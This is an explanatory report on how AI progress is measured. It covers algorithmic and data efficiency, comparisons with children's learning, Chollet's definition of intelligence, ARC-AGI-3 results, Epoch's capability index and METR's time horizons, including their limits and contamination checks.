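LSTM: excess loss ∝ C^−0.067

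early transformer: excess loss ∝ C^−0.089

To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The transformer's advantage, which is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, is proportional to C^0.33, so it roughly doubles each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold.

The correction from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's also matters more at larger scale. At about 10^20 FLOP the two rules give similar results, but beyond that Kaplan's wastes more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

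| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The first two changes together give a gain of about 1,309-fold. Because gains multiply, their share of the total 3,360-fold gain is the ratio of the logarithms, ln 1,309 / ln 3,360 = 88%.

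The conversion from physical to effective compute depends on the size of the training run. One FLOP used with 2023 methods is equivalent to about 20 FLOP used with an LSTM in a run of 10^16 FLOP, and to 3,360 in a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The choice of reference method matters just as much. If a series of mixture-of-experts transformers uses more training compute each year but keeps the same design, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of two under the assumptions of Gundlach and colleagues.

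This also undermines the worked example of 13.5-fold growth. If part of the threefold efficiency gain appears only because compute is growing 4.5-fold, the two factors are not independent, and a halt in compute growth would also slow efficiency gains. Gundlach estimates that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 FLOP improved only about 1.6-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiments used tiny models, and the extrapolation covers more than four orders of magnitude in compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves agree with the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. LSTMs might also do better at large scale with settings that nobody has searched for. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022, but for many models nobody outside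 the company knows whether they did.

Other evidence supports scale dependence in general. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, both well above the constant factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that DeepSeek-V3's most useful innovations were those that work best at scale. However, Ho notes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

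Limits on training compute would stay effective for longer if many efficiency gains appear only in large runs. Forethought argues that developers under a cap would then benefit less from new methods than the historical average suggests. This is plausible for network designs, but relying on it would be unwise, because Magic reported its fiftyfold saving over DeepSeek at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the frontier.

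### Catching up and moving the frontier

Once one company has built a model with a certain capability, others can often reach the same level with much less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes this catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up can be observed because someone eventually trains the lower-compute model. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how much compute today's best model would have needed with last year's methods. Nobody trains that model, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

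Fast catch-up spreads existing capabilities, including dangerous ones, to developers with small budgets, but it does not imply that leading developers can reach new capabilities with equally little compute.

DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, has a 33-fold efficiency gain over BERT if only DistilBERT's own final training run is counted. But distillation cannot produce a model more capable than any already trained.

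Scher's estimate, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025, uses models from 2023 to 2025. It measures their capability with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median fall in required compute was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher judged more reliable was 57-fold, rounded to 60.

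Individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic on the forum LessWrong took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also attributed the high average to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people believe used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the median was still 16-fold and the average was 44-fold. The critic withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but pointed out that removing so little data had changed the average considerably.

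The other objections concern what the scores mean. Test questions can leak into later models' training data, and developers can tune models to popular benchmarks. Both raise scores without an equal gain in capability. Later models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which need less training compute to reach a given score but use more compute on each answer. Scher counts reasoning as a real improvement in method, like the transformer. The critic replied that some of the compute has merely moved from training to run time, so training compute no longer measures all the compute needed for a given level of performance.

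The two disagreed less about the future. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The critic predicted that a year later, the model that reached 65 with the least compute would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. Scher thought this quite likely. Both thought a threefold reduction a year was too low an estimate for catch-up. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

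| Source | What it compares | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of published models | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability scores of frontier models | Up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss in small experiments, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Gundlach | Speedrun at fixed size and data | 2019–2026 | 1.6 | Not given |
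| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Scher | Cheapest models at each score | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 for the overall guess of 20 |

The range for Gundlach and colleagues converts their totals of 485 and 35,860 into yearly rates. The narrow ranges come from controlled experiments and leave out uncertainty about whether the results hold at larger scale or with other methods. The low estimates come from small training runs and exclude post-training. The high estimates include part of the gain from reasoning and, in Scher's case, from distillation. Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

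Scher's 60-fold rate is unsuitable for forecasting what the leading companies will build, and the 1.6-fold rate from the speedrun is unsuitable for forecasting how soon others can copy them.

### The cost of finding better methods

Effective compute includes the gain from a more efficient method but not the compute used to discover it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), for example, describes a search by AI coding agents for a better optimizer in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips, the best result needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The average run took 1.4 chip-hours, so the improvement would save about 0.028 chip-hours on each future run of that size, and it would take 500,000 such runs to save as much compute as the search used.

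The search can save more compute than it uses if the method also works for large models. The example model needs about 5.9 million chip-hours, and saving 2% of them in a single run would save eight times the compute used by the search. But small experiments cannot establish that a method will work at large scale. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones. An innovation whose gain grows with compute may also look unremarkable in a small test, so developers may need expensive experiments to discover it.

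## Data efficiency: how much a system must see to learn

A system is more data-efficient if it needs fewer examples to reach the same performance, and better methods can improve data efficiency as well as reduce compute. Developers care about data efficiency because training compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Data efficiency also comes up in comparisons with people, who learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model.

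### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how performance changes with the amount of training data. For language models, Kim and colleagues use the form

loss = A / D^α + E

Here D is the number of unique tokens in the training set, and E is the loss approached with unlimited data. A sets the size of the excess loss above E, and α sets how quickly that excess shrinks as D grows. To compare two methods, researchers train the new one on D tokens and then calculate D′, the number of tokens the old method would need to reach the same loss. The gain in data efficiency is D′ / D, which is like the compute-equivalent gain but compares tokens instead of FLOP.

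When both curves have the same α and E, the gain is the same at every level of loss:

gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α)

In their experiments α is about 0.24, so a method that cuts A by a third has a gain of 1.5^(1/0.24), or about 5.4. When the curves differ in shape, the gain depends on the chosen level of performance, and a learner that is ahead early may fall behind later. The prequential code avoids this choice by adding up the loss along the whole curve.

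Figures for data efficiency can also differ by many orders of magnitude depending on where the count starts. Training the example model from random parameters took 15 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model may need only a few worked examples in a prompt to learn a new task. In a new environment, such as an unfamiliar game, researchers count the actions an agent takes before it succeeds. By this count, a language model trained on trillions of tokens can learn a new game in fewer moves than a person.

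### Children and language models

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, and fewer than 100 million by age 13. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, used these figures to set the limits for BabyLM, an annual contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. At three-quarters of a word per token, the example model's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard.

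The gap is much smaller in compute. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), judged that 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance. Estimates from the brain's known mechanisms run from about 10^13 to 10^17. Thirteen years are 4.1 × 10^8 seconds, which gives these totals:

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | Total by age 13 (FLOP) | Example model's training compute, as a multiple of the child's |
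|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1,500 |
| 10^15 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| 10^17 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 0.15 |

The model has seen about 110,000 times as many words as the child, but it has used only about 15 times as much compute under the middle estimate of the child's compute. This is because the child has about 4 × 10^15 FLOP available per word, compared with the model's 5.6 × 10^11. Under the highest estimate, the child has used more compute than the model.

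This comparison is rough. Carlsmith estimated how much compute a machine would need to do what the brain does, given the right software, not how many operations the brain itself performs. Much of the brain's activity also has little to do with language. The two learners also end up with different abilities, because the example model was trained on more law, medicine and computer code than any person could read. Some of its 15 trillion tokens therefore gave it a breadth of knowledge that a 13-year-old lacks.

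The word count also leaves out most of what a child takes in. Suppose the senses deliver one megabyte per second for 16 waking hours a day. By age 13 the total is about 270 TB, more than four times the 60 TB of text behind the example model. Most of it is redundant, since one view of a kitchen is much like the next, and nobody knows how much it helps with language. BabyLM had a separate track for models that learned from images as well as text, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the entries beat the organizers' baselines. Entries that learned through interaction with another model did not beat the best text-only ones. Few teams entered these tracks, so the results may reflect the limits of current methods more than how much children gain from images and interaction.

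Children also inherit some structure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and geometry. Chollet argues that evolution can encode only a little information in the genome, and only about stable features of the world, so people probably do not inherit vast amounts of specifically human knowledge. They may still inherit very good ways of learning.

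The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that scaling laws such as Chinchilla's are facts about particular network designs and training algorithms. If so, the 15 trillion tokens that current methods use may be far above the minimum. Children learn language from far less data, which is some evidence for this, though we can't infer from it which method would work in a machine.

### Trading compute for data

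Kim and colleagues tested how far extra compute can replace data by limiting each model to 200 million tokens of web text and setting no limit on compute. The usual approach, repeating the text and enlarging the model, soon stops helping. With too many passes, a model overfits, meaning that its predictions of new text get worse as it fits the training text more closely. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

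One remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update and so discourages memorization. For the larger models, the best setting was about 30 times the standard one. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew. Another remedy was to train several networks separately and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three medium-sized networks did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

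| Method, with 200 million tokens | Best loss | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes and larger models | 3.75 | 1 |
| The same with heavy weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Heavy weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The figures in the last two rows are extrapolated to infinitely large networks and, for ensembles, to infinitely many networks. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained combined five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each and achieved a gain of 3.75.

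The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter pairs 200 million tokens with a model of 10 million parameters, and training it for one pass takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Training five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, each for the 16 passes the recipe suggests, takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 10,000 times as much. Distillation can avoid some of the extra compute at run time. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight networks into a single network one-eighth the size, which kept 83% of the improvement.

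They expect similar gains with more data, because the fitted curves have nearly the same α and E. But their largest training set had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the example model's, so the prediction for frontier models is a long extrapolation.

Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on a pretrained model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, by training it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens with standard settings averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain comes from better settings, since smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised a single copy's score from 30.6% to 35.8% on the same 4 billion tokens. The same changes might also have helped the copy trained on 73 billion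 tokens.

The BabyLM contest gives a broader test of learning from little text. Its main tracks limit training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models in the first contest, in 2023, outscored Llama 2 on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding, although Meta had trained Llama 2 on trillions of words. The winning models used LTG-BERT, a design that combines several recent improvements to the transformer. Many teams tried to imitate childhood learning by ordering the text from easy to hard, mostly without success.

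The contest at first put no limit on repeated passes, and in 2024 the organizers found that entries with more compute tended to score higher. They now allow about ten passes, partly because they consider hundreds of repetitions unlike anything a child experiences. In another contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the winner made 60 passes over its text.

BabyLM still does not limit FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. Choshen and colleagues think the entries are unlikely to use more computation than children do, and simple arithmetic supports this view. One of their baselines, the smallest GPT-2, needs about 10^18 FLOP for ten passes over 100 million words. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it would take 17 minutes to perform that many operations.

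The contest shows that a network can learn a lot of grammar from the amount of language a child hears. Wilcox (2025) adds that the successful models do not yet learn it in a cognitively plausible way. Other abilities are harder to learn from so little text. Choshen and colleagues note that models of this size have trouble learning a new task from examples in a prompt, which much larger models do routinely.

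### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measures how well an agent performs, regardless of how it came to perform that well. Chollet objects that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, after controlling for what it already knew and how much experience it had:

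intelligence = average over tasks of { w × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) }

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and w is the value of reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of training C that lead to a solution, each with probability p(C). P is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it starts with, and E is the relevant new information it receives during training. G is generalization difficulty, the part of the solution that comes from neither the starting system nor the simplest solution to the training examples.

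Chollet measures generalization difficulty (G), priors (P) and experience (E) with Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and a system's initial knowledge would shorten it to 700, so its priors are 0.3. If its experience is also 0.3 and the generalization difficulty is 0.4, the fraction G / (P + E) is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. An otherwise identical learner that needed only 0.1 of experience would get 0.4 / 0.4, or 1. A system that already contains the whole solution gets zero, because nothing is left to generalize.

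Chollet's formula has no term for compute. A system that computes for a year on one example can therefore rank above one that learns the same skill from two examples in a second. Chollet acknowledges this and suggests others could add terms for computation, energy, time or risk.

He also treats inherited knowledge and inherited learning strategies differently. Knowledge counts as a prior and lowers the score, but a good strategy for learning is part of the intelligence he wants to measure. People therefore get credit for learning methods that evolution found, and the search that produced those methods doesn't lower their score. By the same reasoning, a model should get credit for any general learning strategy it acquired in pretraining.

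*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that could guide the design of tests, and did not claim that his was the only true one.

Because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. Chollet instead designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that require only Core Knowledge. Each puzzle shows about three examples of a colored grid before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

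### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, extended the idea to games with ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test has 135 games on a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the basic score for each completed level as

score = (h / a)^2

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

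The foundation tested 458 members of the public, who saw each game only once. It says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to the data in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck.

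AI scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in about eight months. The launch figure below comes from the ARC-AGI-3 paper and the rest from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 97.7% |
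| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 100% |

Part of the jump in September came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Astra's best score was 62.7% with that harness and 99.9% with one that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI had already tripled its earlier scores by changing two such settings (*How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*). The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Even with the standard harness, Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 had two months earlier.

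With the second harness and at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Current models can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from less interaction than a typical successful human player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation had instead expected AI systems to keep needing much more exploration than people, even in games the systems could finish.

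Astra used a lot of compute to save those actions. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game. Human players cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, and the foundation estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. AI model prices cover more than energy, so comparing them with that last figure exaggerates the gap.

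The results do not measure learning from scratch. Astra had gone through pretraining and reinforcement learning before it saw its first game, and the score counts none of that data. The adults in the human tests also had decades of experience, which may have included many video games. ARC-AGI-3 is designed without words, numbers or familiar symbols to make such experience less useful, but this cannot remove the advantage of having learned how to explore and plan.

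Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that models were trained on tasks like those in the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' number code for colors in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones so that memorizing the public games would not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that its harness settings do not specifically target the test, but this does not rule out training on similar games.

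ARC Prize does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and most real work has neither.

### Data from before the count starts

BabyLM's 2026 rules show how easily a count of training words can omit earlier learning. An entry in the larger track may train on up to 100 million words, including any text that a second model writes for it. The second model must come from an approved list, but the rules don't limit its own training. They forbid distillation unless the second model's training words count toward the limit. However, a model trained on trillions of words can still write well-chosen training text for the entry, and only the words in that text count.

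The 17.5-fold gain in mathematics also started from a model that Meta had already pretrained, and Astra's low action counts came after a training run of perhaps 10^27 FLOP. The figure of 100 million words for children leaves out the evolutionary search that preceded their learning.

For a company that wants a finished model to learn its internal software, the earlier training is already done, so the relevant figure is the small number of extra examples the model needs. But someone who argues that a new design could reach the frontier with very little data needs evidence from systems that start with random parameters. The leading ARC-AGI-3 scores don't provide this evidence, because they all come from heavily pretrained models. Kim and colleagues did train models from scratch, and their largest measured gain in data efficiency was less than fourfold, while the gap between the example model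 and a child is 110,000-fold.

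## Benchmark scores, capability indexes and time horizons

Most benchmarks record only whether a model gets each task right, though ARC-AGI-3 counts how many moves the model needs. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability and stops being informative once the best models approach the maximum score. Researchers have therefore built broader measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's success on software tasks as a length of human working time.

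### What a single score means

Whether a score reflects a wider ability, such as skill at mathematics, depends on how well the benchmark's tasks represent that ability.

Most benchmarks have a floor. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a score of 30% is close to no knowledge at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, correct for guessing with

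corrected score = (score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

which turns 30% into 7% and 62.5% into 50%. The correction cannot separate models that are all at the floor. GPT-2 is much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Benchmark scores also have a ceiling, often below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Near the ceiling, rankings depend on a handful of questions. On a 200-question test, for example, scores of 98% and 99% differ by two answers.

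A benchmark is saturated when the leading models are so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. ARC-AGI-3 reached that point about six months after its launch. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes another case, a set of tasks that models must solve without first writing out their reasoning. Astra solved nearly all of them, so the paper could only place Astra's time horizon between eight minutes and an hour.

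Small models can also saturate a benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimated the best score attainable by models with 13 billion parameters. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition math problems, this estimate rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it reached only 52%, and larger models kept their advantage.

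Designers respond to saturation with harder tests, often choosing tasks that current models fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators filtered out questions that the best models of the time could answer. A low score at launch therefore partly reflects the filtering and is weak evidence about how models compare with people.

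A score can also rise through contamination, when test questions get into a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on two mathematics tests. The AIME 2025 competition took place in February 2025, so models released earlier could not have trained on its questions. MATH-500 is older than all the models compared. If later models had memorized AIME answers, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, the difference was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Modest contamination remains possible, and the check would miss a model that had memorized both tests.

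### How Epoch AI builds its index

The ECI rests on a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relates them by

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark has a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

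Solving the equation for capability gives

capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

With a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is 0.99 units below the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 88% is 1.99 units above it, so the two models are about 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores put them only 1.5 units apart. Raising a score from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units at a slope of 1, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 0.70.

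A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. To keep those links strong, the researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

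The benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its published index, which puts GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-4.5 at 137. Because the zero point is arbitrary, this difference does not mean that GPT-5 is 9% more capable.

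Many models can run at several levels of reasoning effort, and the ECI uses each model's best setting. The index therefore measures a model's best performance, and a user on a lower-effort setting may get worse results.

The equation assumes that a single number can sum up a model's capability, a simplification that Ho and colleagues accept is false but find useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation explains 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models do better. Scores on individual benchmarks are therefore more useful to a company choosing a model for one kind of work.

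Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, because almost every model scores near zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overstates how difficult these benchmarks are.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is measured in familiar units, such as minutes or hours. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR's fitted curve predicts that it has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

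The first step is to time people on a set of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 for the original study. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. A longer one, writing specialized chip code to speed up a trading simulation, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or the researchers' estimate where they had no usable times.

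Next, each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The final step fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

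For a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes, and the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks is 23%. In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the AI takes. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

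The people who were timed also lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors working on METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

Employers may care more about a 99% horizon, but nobody has a good way to measure one. METR (2026) estimates that measuring it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of tasks impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

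### The narrow range of tasks

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and, in the original suite, automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which includes novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of using automatic tests.

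In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The method hardly works when the time a person needs for a task has little relation to whether an AI succeeds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives METR's tests of video understanding as an example. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

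A small suite is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and that METR had published descriptions of the pool they came from. Most of the tasks described at about that length are in cybersecurity and machine learning. A developer could buy or generate similar tasks for training and raise its model's time horizon more than the model's general ability.

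METR (2026) checked for contamination by removing the public tasks, about 15% of the total. This changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the model does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

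### Measuring the newest models

A time horizon is hard to measure when a model can do nearly all the tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with it, most results stayed within the earlier margins of error. But the enlarged suite was nearly saturated within weeks (METR, 2026). None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

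Claude Opus 4.6 was the leading model in March 2026, when METR tested how much its results depended on the method. The last two rows below apply METR's percentage estimates for recent models to the 12-hour figure:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
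| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | About 8 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |

In the third row, giving the model extra successes surprisingly lowers its 50% horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

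Errors in the task lengths matter most for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some of the longest tasks probably have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

The choice of tasks adds even more uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because a suite that happens to be easy raises every model's result. This reasoning is weaker for the newest models, which are near the limit of what the suite can measure, because most reasonable changes of method lower their 50% horizons more than those of older models.

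METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

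Models did much worse on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore does not imply that a model can do a week of a researcher's work.

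Much longer horizons would be even harder to interpret. METR points out that its original tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A model with a three-year horizon on solitary tasks might not be able to do what a team does in three years.

### Equal steps on an unequal scale

The claim that AI improved more this year than last requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal improvements. Nobody has shown that either measure has this property, which is a serious objection to both.

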